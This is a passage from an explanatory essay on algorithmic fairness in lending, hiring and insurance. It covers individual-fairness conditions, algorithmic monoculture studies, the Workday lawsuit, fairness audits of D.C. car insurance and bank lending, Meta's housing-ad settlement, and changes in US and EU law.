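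A defender of the definition can reply that this is wrong but not unfair. Jung and colleagues tell a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, whom police hit during the protests at Columbia University in the 1960s. He reportedly said that they had treated him unjustly, because he had done nothing to provoke them, but not unfairly, because they were doing the same to everyone else. This distinction defends the definition by narrowing what it covers. A bank that satisfies the Lipschitz condition can say that it has been consistent, but it may still have treated its customers unjustly.

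Fleisher's deeper objection is that the metric requires moral judgments before the definition can be of any use. Two borrowers might have identical records, except that one missed six payments while she was in hospital. To decide whether they are similar, the bank has to decide whether it is fair to hold her illness against her, which is the question it wanted a definition of fairness to answer.

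He is right that the condition can't settle this, but it can force the bank to give an answer and stick to it. Once the bank says that illness doesn't count, it can't make an exception for a customer it dislikes, and anyone who thinks illness should count knows what to argue against. This is much of the value of Dwork and colleagues' demand that metrics be public. Idaho's public scoring guide for the LSI–R, for example, lets critics see exactly how many points a prisoner gets for being unemployed. Other definitions of fairness also require moral judgments. Someone who insists on equal approval rates has to decide which groups to compare and whether the differences between them are anybody's fault.

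The reply works less well for some of the methods that researchers use. A full Mahalanobis distance for 100 features has 5,050 weights, and few citizens could find the one that harms them. The methods of Jung's and Bechavod's groups don't produce a metric to publish. A critic could still read the panel's answers, but would have to guess the reasons for them.

Fleisher also warns that metrics learned from people may absorb their unconscious biases. Ilvento requires only that the arbiter be free of explicit bias, which doesn't rule out unconscious bias. If arbiters consistently see a black applicant's late payments as a character flaw and a white applicant's as bad luck, a more accurate learning method will reproduce that bias more accurately. Checking the answers for such patterns would help, but the auditor would need a standard of similarity that didn't come from the arbiters.

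His last objection is that for many tasks no metric can exist, because the values involved have no common scale. A college may admire one applicant for her violin playing and another for raising her younger brothers, and not know how different that makes them. Lending is easier because the bank mostly cares about repayment. Jung and colleagues' framework allows the college to place no constraint on such a pair. That may be the most honest choice, but then neither applicant could use the other's treatment to show that the college had been unfair to her.

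## What happens when many decisions fall on the same person

A violinist rejected by one college can apply to another that cares more about music. O'Neil objects that a widely used score can take away this second chance. She argues that scale turns a harmful model from a local nuisance into a force that shapes people's lives, and that the big models in hiring, health and banking are setting norms with "something very close to the power of law." Her main example is the credit record, since a bad one can keep someone from getting an apartment, a job and the car to travel between them.

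Suppose an applicant tries ten employers that each reject half the people who apply. If they decide independently, all ten will reject her about one time in a thousand (½¹⁰ = 1/1,024). If they all use the same score and the same cut-off, all ten will reject her half the time. She gets five offers on average in both cases, but with a shared score she always gets either ten or none.

Researchers call this shared arrangement algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that it can wrong people. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), they consider it unfair to exclude the same people everywhere, even if the algorithm is accurate overall. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) add that Creel and Hellman object even when the excluded people share no characteristic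 such as race or sex. In later work, Creel argues that the excluded could reasonably reject the system if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer people. She prefers an alternative in which each firm adds some randomness of its own.

The lottery that the Lipschitz condition requires would make it less likely that every lender refuses the same person. When approval chances rose steadily between scores of 600 and 700, the woman who scored 652 had a 52 percent chance of a loan. If ten lenders used her score but ran separate lotteries, the chance that all ten would refuse her would be about 1 in 1,500. If they all used a fixed cut-off of 660, all ten would refuse her.

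### What one vendor's records show

Employers rarely see one another's rejections, so it is hard to find out how often the same person is rejected everywhere. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) used records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. The models differ, but they mostly use the same games, and pymetrics reuses a person's results for 330 days, so one poor performance can affect almost a year of applications.

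The records cover 4.2 million applications from December 2018 to December 2022. The models recommended against about 42 percent of them, which usually meant that no human considered the applicant further. Among people who applied for four positions, 10 percent got no recommendations, compared with about 3 percent if every decision had been independent and equally strict. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4 percent got none, compared with about one in 6,000 under the same assumptions. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison, using the rejection rates of the positions people had actually applied for, and also found that more people were rejected from every position than chance would produce.

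The figure for ten applications is less reliable than it looks, because only 522 people sent exactly ten, and 4 percent of them is about 20 people. The figure for four applications is based on more than 35,000 people. But 84 percent of applicants applied only once through pymetrics, and the study can't show how they fared with employers that used other vendors.

It is also unclear how much of the pattern comes from sharing a vendor. Some applicants may be weaker, and employers using separate systems would tend to reject them too. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality. They compared their results with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, they found that applicants were rejected by every employer they applied to about as often as independent decisions would predict.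 However, the experimenters had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in quality that would make rejections cluster.

The same experiment shows that independent decisions don't guarantee an applicant success. The companies called back only about a quarter of applicants, so by chance alone about 6 percent of people would get no callback after ten applications, more than the 4 percent at pymetrics. The two figures measure different things, since a callback is harder to get than a pymetrics recommendation. Still, an applicant may be better off with one lenient vendor than with ten strict employers who decide independently.

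To see whether the rejected applicants could be recommended elsewhere, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 people through 495 of its models. Each person received at least 52 recommendations. Because nobody applies for every job, the researchers also looked only at positions that shared applicants with the ones each person had chosen. A person then needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of total rejection below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if the models had been independent. These applicants therefore faced a much longer search, but not the complete exclusion that O'Neil fears.

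At 10.6 percent of the positions tested, the models recommended Black applicants at less than four-fifths the rate of the most recommended racial group, a difference too large to attribute to chance. About 26 percent of the applications from people who identified as Black went to these positions. Across all positions combined, the recommendation rates were 52.5 percent for Black applicants and 58.3 percent for white applicants, a ratio above four-fifths.

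*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that sharing a supplier matters much less than sharing a model. In its simulated job market, firms used language models to rank résumés. Somewhat more applicants got no interviews when all the firms used models from one company than when each firm picked a model at random. This increase was fairly small compared with the effect of every firm using the same model.

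### Do more people miss out?

Hedden and Raghavan think critics have exaggerated the danger, because ten employers with ten vacancies will hire ten people whether or not they share a score. Suppose two firms will each hire one of three candidates. If they share a ranking, the firm that goes first takes the top candidate and the other takes the runner-up, so a rejection from one firm doesn't mean a rejection from all. One candidate is left over whether the firms share a ranking or use separate ones, and when every ranking is equally likely, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being that person.

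This is a good answer where the number of places is fixed, as it roughly is for jobs, but a bank that finds more applicants above its cut-off can usually lend to more people. Hedden and Raghavan accept that with fixed cut-offs, separate algorithms would leave fewer people with nothing, though they point out that this assumes more jobs. Assuming more loans is reasonable, although some of the extra borrowers would default. O'Neil's claim about scale is therefore stronger for credit than for hiring.

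Even with a fixed number of jobs, it matters whether the same people miss out every year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm will consider new qualifications and recent performance at work, and that separate algorithms can also reject the same person repeatedly. Their reply is less reassuring for someone who has been out of work, because she has no recent performance to show.

Monoculture may also hurt employers. In a 2021 model by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, two firms each hire one person, using either their own judgement or a more accurate shared algorithm. Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. Yet if both use it, their hires can be worse on average than if both had used their own judgement, because two independent opinions contain more information than one.

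Raghavan's later work with Hedden qualifies this result. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms with separate rankings hired better people than firms that shared one equally accurate ranking. But firms did best when they averaged their separate scores and shared the average. Hedden and Raghavan admit that this may be impractical, since someone would first have to pay for all the separate assessments.

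The objection they take most seriously is that a shared system may stop learning about people. If the first few recruiters on a hiring platform happen to scroll past a candidate, the platform may stop showing her to anyone, and nobody will find out that she was good. They simulated a series of people choosing between two options, each picking the one with the better record so far. People identified the better option less often when they all used the same record than when they split into groups with separate records. An unlucky start could permanently put everyone who shared a record off the better option, while groups with other records might still try it.

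However, separate systems have a drawback for poorer applicants. Hedden and Raghavan cite work by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg showing that candidates who send more applications tend to get better matches when firms rank people differently, but not when firms share a ranking. People with more money can usually send more applications.

### When every lender is fair but the result isn't

The Lipschitz condition applies to one classifier at a time. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) examined what happens when several classifiers that each satisfy the condition judge the same person. Someone applying for a loan or a college place cares most about getting at least one acceptance. They therefore call a group of lenders "OR-fair" if any two people's chances of at least one acceptance differ by no more than the distance between those two people.

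Take two applicants with scores of 610 and 600 and the lottery described above. The distance between them is 0.1, and each lender gives them chances of 10 percent and 0, so every lender satisfies the condition. If an applicant has a chance p with each of n independent lenders, her chance of at least one acceptance is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten lenders, the applicant at 610 has a 65 percent chance of at least one approval, while the one at 600 still has no chance. The gap is more than six times what the metric allows. The table compares them with two applicants who are also 0.1 apart but have much better chances of approval.

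| Number of lenders | Gap when the chances are 10% and 0% | Gap when the chances are 60% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 10 points |
| 2 | 19 points | 9 points |
| 5 | 41 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 65 points | 0.1 points |

If one applicant has a chance p of acceptance at each of two lenders that decide independently, and another has a chance q, the gap between their chances of at least one acceptance is (p − q)(2 − p − q). The second lender therefore widens the original gap of p − q when acceptance is rare (p + q is less than 1) and narrows it when acceptance is common (p + q is more than 1). Dwork and Ilvento prove that the problem can arise under any metric that puts at least one pair of people at a distance strictly between 0 and 1.

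It is harder to say whether this is unjust. The applicant at 600 is no worse off because the one at 610 has found a loan. If the ten lenders shared a single lottery, so that they all approved or all refused each person, the gap would stay at 10 points and the lenders would be OR-fair. But the only change would be that the 610 applicant's chance of a loan fell from 65 percent to 10. The monoculture that O'Neil attacks would thus satisfy the formal condition that independent lenders violate, even though independent lenders would give the applicant at 610 a better chance.

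Dwork and Ilvento also describe a simpler unfairness, which is harder to defend. Suppose two people both score 610, but one applies to two lenders and the other to ten. The first has a 19 percent chance of getting a loan and the second has a 65 percent chance, although the distance between them is zero and no single lender has treated them differently. Students who can afford more application fees have the same advantage with colleges, and a long search for a loan can lower a borrower's credit score.

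Sometimes a person needs several acceptances at once. In one of the paper's examples, a university admits ten students with the same academic record, two of whom can already pay. The aid office gives all ten an equal chance of a full grant. Their chances of attending are still unequal, even though the aid decision looks fair, because the two who can pay will attend whatever happens, while the others depend partly or wholly on the grant.

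O'Neil's example of an apartment, a job and a car is similar. Suppose one person has a 90 percent chance of getting each and another has an 80 percent chance. If the decisions are independent, their chances of getting all three are 73 and 51 percent, so the 10-point gap between them grows to 22 points. If a single shared decision settled all three, these chances would rise to 90 and 80 percent, but the second person's chance of getting none would also rise, from less than 1 percent to 20 percent. Sharing a score therefore helps people who need every acceptance and harms those who need only one.

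### What it would take to fix the combination

Dwork and Ilvento give one condition under which separate lenders are safe. A group of lenders that is OR-fair and gives everyone at least an even chance of a loan stays OR-fair when another lender joins, if the new lender is fair and also gives everyone at least an even chance. The members of a group don't each have to meet this standard if the group as a whole does. A regulator could therefore sort lenders into groups and check each group, but it would need to know every lender's rule and who applies where. Few banks would want to give their riskiest applicants an even chance of a loan.

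The lenders could instead treat people more alike. To keep the gap between the chances of the applicants at 600 and 610 within 10 percentage points after ten decisions, each lender could give the applicant at 610 only about a 1 percent chance of a loan. This would leave her worse off, and every lender would have to know how many others she was going to try.

Coordination is easier when decisions compete for the same person, as advertisements do. Suppose an employer bids 80 percent of the time to show a job advertisement to each of two equally qualified women. A seller of household goods, who always outbids the employer, bids for one woman 70 percent of the time because she has just had a baby, and for the other 20 percent of the time. The new mother will see the job advertisement 24 percent of the time and the other woman 64 percent, although the employer treated them identically.

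Under Dwork and Ilvento's remedy, RandomizeThenClassify, the platform first picks an advertiser at random and then lets only that advertiser decide whether to bid. If a coin toss decides which advertiser is picked, each woman sees the job advertisement 40 percent of the time. The platform can do this without any change to the advertisers' own systems, but it shows fewer advertisements. The second woman would see one of the two only half the time, compared with 84 percent before, so a platform that earns its money from advertising has an obvious reason to refuse.

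An employer that notices it is reaching too few women might bid more for women in general. Dwork and Ilvento warn that this could equalize the figures for men and women by reaching more women without children, while the household-goods seller kept outbidding the employer for mothers.

### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal court in San Francisco, is the best-known legal test of one vendor's influence over many employers. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening features, and all of them turned him down. Mobley alleges that the software blocked him before employers had considered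 him, according to Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (2026).

The court has not decided whether any of this is true, but it has ruled on who can sue and for what. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) summarizes these rulings. Applicants may sue Workday as an agent of the employers that use its tools, but only over what Workday's own AI does, not over screening by criteria the employer chose. In May 2025 the court provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over join a nationwide age-discrimination claim. Three more named applicants have since joined Mobley, and this year they added a claim of sex discrimination.

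In June 2026, Sellers reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that Judge Rita Lin had refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday. The claims were made under California's civil-rights law, according to Morgan (2026) in *Lin lets California FEHA claims proceed in Workday Lawsuit*. Workday, which is based in California, had argued that this law did not apply. Lin called the argument "odd" because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of every state and country instead, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

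More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse the applicants' request for a wider class action, which the company said could include millions of people. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The court will hear the class action request on 9 March 2027.

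Workday's defence depends partly on whether its customers share a score. More than 11,500 organizations use its software, but the company says that two different firms built the three disputed features with different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. If so, employers that use Workday may screen applicants in different ways. Rejections could still cluster, as they did with pymetrics, which also built different models for different clients. But pymetrics reused the same game results, and nobody has shown that Workday's tools produce a similar pattern.

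Mobley's rejections alone can't show that the employers' decisions were linked. If 100 employers each independently rejected 98 percent of their applicants, about 13 percent of people who applied to all of them would be rejected by every one. To win, Mobley also has to connect the rejections to his race, age or disability.

Better evidence would come from tracking many applicants across employers. The court has refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data, because the data belong to the employers, who keep them in separate accounts that Workday isn't free to open. Bommasani and colleagues could do such a study only because pymetrics agreed to give them its records.

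## What auditors, lenders and regulators test for

Derek Mobley can't get the records that would show whether Workday's customers kept rejecting the same people. A regulator can often order companies to hand over such records. O'Neil's auditing firm, ORCAA, has a method for testing them called Explainable Fairness. Its basic rule, according to the firm's slides *Explainable Fairness* (2022), is that no group should do better than another on average without a valid explanation.

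### Arguing about the explanation

Student lending is one of ORCAA's examples. The auditor chooses an outcome, such as the interest rate, and estimates each borrower's race, because most lenders don't record it. She compares the groups' average rates. If Black borrowers pay more, the lender may propose legitimate factors that would justify the difference, such as FICO scores or salaries. If the regulator accepts FICO scores, the auditor measures the gap again after controlling for them.

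The result of an audit depends heavily on which factors the regulator accepts as legitimate. *Navigating Risk and Fairness in P&C Insurance with Algorithmic Auditing* (Nibbelin, 2026) reports a talk in which O'Neil explained this to actuaries using graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. The university admitted men at a higher rate than women, but women tended to apply to the more competitive departments. O'Neil said that there was both an overall gap and parity within departments. An auditor will find a large gap unless they accept the choice of department as a legitimate factor, in which case they will find little wrong.

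She added that judges and regulators tend to prefer factors that people can control or that relate directly to risk. Some cases are still hard to judge. The slides list a student's major as a possible explanation for a higher interest rate, but colleges sometimes steer students towards particular majors to improve their graduation rates. ORCAA's website suggests that men's longer experience might explain why they get more interviews than women. Binns's account of fairness implies that a regulator who accepts this explanation has to assume that women had a fair chance to gain the experience.

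*Explainable Fairness in Regulatory Algorithmic Auditing* (O'Neil, Sargeant and Appel, 2024) sets out the method for lawyers in the West Virginia Law Review. The main steps are the same as in the slides, but the slides stopped at "an unexplained disparity" after measuring the gap a second time. In the article's flowchart, which O'Neil showed the actuaries, the company can keep proposing factors until the regulator finds the remaining gap acceptable and calls the system fair, or the company runs out of explanations and the regulator calls it unfair.

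Like Dwork and colleagues' condition, Explainable Fairness compares people who are alike in the ways that matter. But it doesn't require the auditor to say how far apart two people are, or limit how much a factor may count once she has accepted it. Suppose an insurer charges drivers of every race $50 more for each point lower their credit score is. Premiums for two drivers ten points apart will differ by $500. If the regulator accepts credit scores, the second measurement will attribute the whole difference to credit scores and show no racial gap. A Lipschitz condition on premiums could forbid that difference if the metric put the two drivers close together.

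The method also uses averages, so an insurer that overcharged half of its Black customers and undercharged the other half by the same amount could pass.

### The car-insurance test

The slides work through an example from car insurance. The outcome is the loss ratio, the share of premiums that the insurer pays out for losses:

loss ratio = losses / premium = 1 − expense ratio − profit ratio

If an insurer collects $1,000, pays $600 for losses, spends $300 running the business and keeps $100, its loss ratio is 0.6. ORCAA argues for this outcome because expenses could legitimately differ between races but profits probably couldn't.

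The auditor then fits a linear regression, which finds the straight-line relationship that best matches the data:

loss ratio = c + β₁ × race + error

Race is 1 for drivers whom the auditor infers to be white, Asian or Pacific Islander, and 0 for everyone else, so β₁ is the difference between the two groups' average loss ratios. If β₁ is 0.1, the first group gets back an average of ten cents more per dollar of premium. If β₁ is very small or could easily be due to chance, the test ends there.

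Otherwise the insurer can propose a legitimate factor, such as a credit-based insurance score, which uses credit records to predict losses. The factor usually has to pass a balancing test, which measures how well the score predicts the loss ratio and divides that by how closely the score tracks race. ORCAA measures both with R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a regression on another explains. If credit scores explain 3 percent of the variation in loss ratios, and race explains 6 percent of the variation in credit scores, the result is 0.5.

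The regulator sets a minimum for this number and a maximum for the link between the factor and race. It also limits how well all the accepted factors together can predict race. The slides leave all three limits blank. If two factors pass, say the value of the car and the FICO score, the auditor runs the regression again:

loss ratio = c + β₁ × race + β₂ × value + β₃ × FICO + error

If β₁ is still large, the insurer has an unexplained disparity.

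In a comment on the slides, Jacob Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, pointed out that some costs are the same for every policy, so they take up a larger share of the premium on a cheap car. Insurers would therefore have a good reason to use the car's value even if it were highly correlated with race. He suggested allowing any factor with a clear causal link to expenses, and added, "But we need to figure this out."

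A more basic flaw in the balancing test is that a factor can fail because the insurer has priced it accurately. Suppose drivers with poor credit cause twice the losses and the insurer charges them exactly twice as much. The loss ratio is then the same for good and bad credit, so credit scores explain none of its variation and the test result is zero. The test would make more sense if it measured how well the factor predicts losses instead of loss ratios.

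### What D.C.'s drivers pay

The District of Columbia's insurance department, DISB, hired ORCAA to apply the method to real policies, and adopted that better version of the balancing test in principle. It collected data from 23 insurers for 2019 to 2021 (DISB, 2024). Its *Report on Market Conduct Examination* defines premiums as racially equitable if the difference between racial groups' average premiums is small enough after accounting for "allowed factors".

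The insurers did not know their customers' races, so ORCAA inferred them from first names, surnames and addresses, using a method that relies partly on census data. Auditors can thus detect discrimination using redundant encodings, the same clues that let a formula discriminate without a race field. But the inferred races are guesses, and a white driver in a mostly Black neighborhood is more likely than other white drivers to be mislabeled, so the method can confuse the effects of race with those of address. This is less of a problem in D.C., which doesn't let car insurers set rates by territory.

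Black drivers paid an average of $1,031 a year and white drivers $705, a gap of $326. DISB allowed ORCAA to account for factors that had a plausible connection with losses or that DISB did not expect to be strongly correlated with race. Accounting for these factors, which included age, driving record, the car's age and coverage limits, reduced the gap by about a sixth, to $271.

The part of the data that included usable records of losses complicates this result.

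| Inferred race | Average premium | Average losses | Losses per dollar of premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | $710 | $256 | $0.36 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | $735 | $280 | $0.38 |
| Hispanic | $859 | $370 | $0.43 |
| Black | $1,024 | $612 | $0.60 |

Insurers charged Black drivers $314 more than white drivers but paid out $355 more for their losses, so before expenses they kept less from the average Black driver than from the average white one. If ORCAA had used the loss ratio, as it recommends in its own slides, the disparity would have favored Black drivers. DISB chose to emphasize premiums because consumers notice them and the premium data were more complete. Those are reasonable grounds, but both measures are sensible and they give opposite answers, so the method can't settle whether D.C.'s premiums are fair until someone justifies choosing one over the other.

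The loss figures also don't show whether a careful Black driver pays the same as an equally careful white one. They are averages, and more than 80 percent of drivers in every group made no claim during the period. The $271 gap comes closer to showing this, but the data lacked credit-based insurance scores and homeowner discounts, both of which insurers commonly use. DISB could not tell how much of the gap these would explain, or whether it should accept them as an explanation. An industry representative had told Congress that credit scores were connected with hard braking and acceleration. DISB replied that it would accept braking itself as a factor, but that a stand-in for braking should have to pass a balancing test. It left that test for later and set no limit on the acceptable gap.

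DISB had already approved the insurers' rates as not "unfairly discriminatory". It also thought wealth might contribute to the gap in premiums, since richer drivers are more likely to have off-street parking and to pay for small repairs without filing a claim. It proposed considering subsidies or tax credits for such problems, which would move the cost from insurers to taxpayers. Insurance agents quoted lower prices than other sales channels, and Black customers were less likely to get their quotes from an agent, which fits O'Neil's remark that machines process the poor while people deal with the privileged.

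### What American banks measure

Banks have done this kind of testing for much longer than ORCAA, but they rarely discuss it in public. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), the first study of its kind, is based on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside consultants from dozens of organizations about how lenders look for discrimination. The sample left out small banks and state regulators, and interviewees may have described their employers too favorably.

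Two legal concepts shape these tests. Disparate treatment means basing a decision on a protected characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group. A lender may defend such a rule by showing that it meets a legitimate business need.

Banks review the data that go into a model to avoid disparate treatment. Some keep green, yellow and red lists of variables. Green variables have a clear connection with credit, yellow ones need more analysis, and red ones are banned. Many banks test for disparate impact with the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by another's. A bank that approves 30 percent of one group and 60 percent of another has a ratio of 0.5. Others use the difference between the groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation.

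One lawyer's institution had a much easier test. It compared the gap between the default rates a model predicted for Black and white borrowers with the gap in past records, and considered the model low-risk if the predicted gap was no larger. This checks something close to calibration but, as Friedler and colleagues would point out, it takes the past records at face value.

Banks infer race from surnames and addresses too. The CFPB, the federal consumer-finance regulator, published a paper on the technique, and many lenders took that as permission to use it. The technique also gives them a reason not to ask borrowers their race, although asking would be more accurate. An engineer reported that firms mostly tested for race and sex because that seemed to satisfy regulators, although the law also protects other groups.

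*The Fair Lending Model* cites "Fairness Through Awareness", but the banks it describes compare groups, and nobody reported using a similarity metric to measure the distance between two applicants. Dwork's group had suggested that a regulator might supply the metric. Judging by their own accounts, the banks would probably need a regulator to do so, because they seldom test for anything they don't expect an examiner to ask about.

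### Looking for a fairer model

A bank that finds a disparate impact is supposed to look for a less discriminatory algorithm, one that performs about as well with a smaller gap between groups. Most of the people Black and colleagues interviewed described "drop-one" analysis, in which the bank removes one input, retrains the model and checks whether the gap has shrunk. This may work for a simple formula, but in a complex model the remaining inputs can often replace the missing one. Several interviewees considered the method out of date.

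Some lenders do much better by training thousands of models with different designs and choosing the fairest of those whose performance is within 1 or 2 percent of the best. Race is never an input to the models, and the bank uses the inferred races only to compare finished models. This is probably the most practical idea in the study. It goes further than Explainable Fairness, which tests whether the company has a good reason for the gap but doesn't require it to check whether another model would serve the same purpose with a smaller gap.

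Each bank makes a business decision about how much performance to give up for a fairer model, and often it will give up none. One consultant recalled modelers who rejected an alternative that scored 0.49 on a standard measure because the original scored 0.50. The consultant complained that the same firms let a model deteriorate by 2.5 or 5 percent before retraining it. An executive may also reject a fairer model and accept the legal risk.

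Fear of disparate treatment makes the search harder. Many banks don't let the people who build models see data on race, or even the test results. One engineer described a long back-and-forth after a team was told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Another bank gives its modelers a tool that estimates bias but limits how often they can use it, because repeated runs could reveal which changes track race. These rules apply the "fairness through blindness" that Dwork and colleagues criticized to the staff as well as the model.

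Black and colleagues asked why lenders do any of this. The main answer was examinations, in which a regulator's staff inspect a bank's work whether or not anyone has complained. A lawyer said that avoiding an unpleasant examination mattered more than the risk of a lawsuit. A consultant said of firms that test, "They do it because they're afraid of regulation." Employment law has no comparable system of inspections, so it relies mainly on rejected applicants to complain, and applicants like Mobley seldom know enough to do so. But examinations can also reward paperwork. Some banks put their effort into documents that justify a gap, and one lawyer's firm often skipped statistical tests for models that used ordinary credit data.

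### Meta's housing advertisements

Regulators can set a numerical target if they choose one outcome and one measure. *Algorithm Audits* (2025), an unsigned set of slides from the California Assembly, gives a settlement between the US Justice Department and Meta as an example. The slides use the frameworks on ORCAA's website, including the Explainable Fairness flowchart, without naming the firm.

The government alleged that Meta's software skewed who saw housing advertisements. For example, if an advertiser chose an audience that was half women, the software might show the advertisement mostly to men. In a settlement that a federal court entered in June 2022, Meta agreed to build a Variance Reduction System to bring the actual audience closer to the eligible one. The two sides measure the difference between these audiences with the Earthmover distance, according to a letter to the court from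 the U.S. Department of Justice (2023).

For two categories at distance 1 from each other, the variance is the share of impressions (the times the advertisement appears on someone's screen) that would have to move from one category to the other to match the eligible audience. If women make up 50 percent of that audience but receive 42 percent of the impressions, the variance is 8 percent. The settlement requires a set share of advertisements to stay within a given variance. The table gives the targets for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, and the results that Guidehouse's *Meta VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) confirmed for May to August 2024.

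| Characteristic and permitted variance | Target for April 2023 | Target for December 2023 | Result in mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10 percent | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5 percent | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10 percent | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5 percent | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target, but about one advertisement in seven still had a racial variance above 10 percent. Guidehouse, the reviewer Meta proposed with the Justice Department's consent, recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied and tested Meta's process on artificial data. It found that the results were sensitive to how confident Meta had to be before assigning someone a race. Meta also adds random noise to the estimated racial totals to protect users, a method called differential privacy.

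The settlement uses a form of statistical parity, with the advertiser's chosen audience as the standard. It compares the makeup of two audiences without measuring how similar any two users are, so it doesn't apply Dwork's fairness condition, despite the shared name. Her group used the Earthmover distance to measure how different two groups of people are for a task.

It therefore has parity's weaknesses. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* points out that the settlement counts impressions instead of people, so Meta could comply without giving more individuals a meaningful chance to see an ad. If 50 men each see an apartment ad once and one woman sees it 50 times, half the impressions go to women and the variance is zero. The settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026.

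### The federal retreat from disparate impact

While Meta was meeting its targets, the federal government turned against disparate impact, the legal theory behind much of this testing. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which suggested that disparate-impact liability "violates our Constitution", as Black and colleagues quote it. According to the Leadership Conference's *Disparate Impact in AI Accountability Sources*, the Justice Department then rescinded parts of its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programs that receive federal money, in December 2025.

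The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) changed the rules for lenders, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the rule expressly eliminates the "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The CFPB reasoned that a ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race does not refer to an action's effects, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026). Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the agency had not taken this position in nearly 50 years, and that most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it.

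The rule doesn't settle what the Equal Credit Opportunity Act means. Black and colleagues write that courts have consistently read the act as prohibiting disparate impact, and NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) describes a federal lawsuit in the District of Columbia to strike the rule down. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) warns lenders that disparate impact also remains illegal under the Fair Housing Act and in many states. A mortgage lender therefore still has to worry about it under federal law. For a car loan like the one in the opening example, a borrower might have to rely on state law or persuade a court that the CFPB has misread the statute.

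The same rule restricts special-purpose credit programs, which let lenders design loans for disadvantaged groups. These programs were the closest thing in American lending to what Dwork and colleagues call fair affirmative action. NCLC says the rule effectively ends them for for-profit lenders.

The change in inspections may matter more than the change in liability. Before it amended the rule, the CFPB had announced that it would no longer supervise or pursue lenders for bias on statistical evidence alone. If banks test mainly because examiners check, many will probably test less. Black and colleagues conducted their interviews before the rule took effect, so the study can't show whether banks now test less. Some banks may keep testing because a later administration could bring the inspections back, or because of state law. In July 2025, Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with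 the student lender Earnest over unlawful practices that included its use of AI.

### The right to a reason

American borrowers still have a separate protection. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) uses this rule as a case study in legal demands for explanations. The bank that refused the woman with 652 points has to name the main things that counted against her, such as late payments or high debts, and can't just reply that she needed 660.

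Giving a rejected loan applicant a list of reasons addresses part of O'Neil's complaint about opacity. The applicant can then correct a mistake in her record or pay down a debt. But she still can't tell whether the bank approved someone almost identical, because the list contains nothing about other applicants.

European law covers the company that produces a credit score as well as the lender that uses it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. American fair-lending law covers lenders but not the vendors of credit scores.

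In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the court said what an explanation must contain. A mobile-phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that such customers are entitled to an intelligible account of how the system used their data, and that a complicated formula doesn't count as one. It suggested that a company might explain how different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. This is much better protection than Houston's teachers had when SAS kept its scoring method secret.

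Explanations help only people who ask for them, but the EU's AI Act also puts duties on companies that apply before anyone complains. The act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. It also treats systems that price life and health insurance as high-risk, but not those that price car insurance. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes the transparency and fairness requirements for high-risk systems. Developers must examine their data for bias, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. When the act was adopted in 2024, these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

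## Which of O'Neil's harms the formal condition prevents

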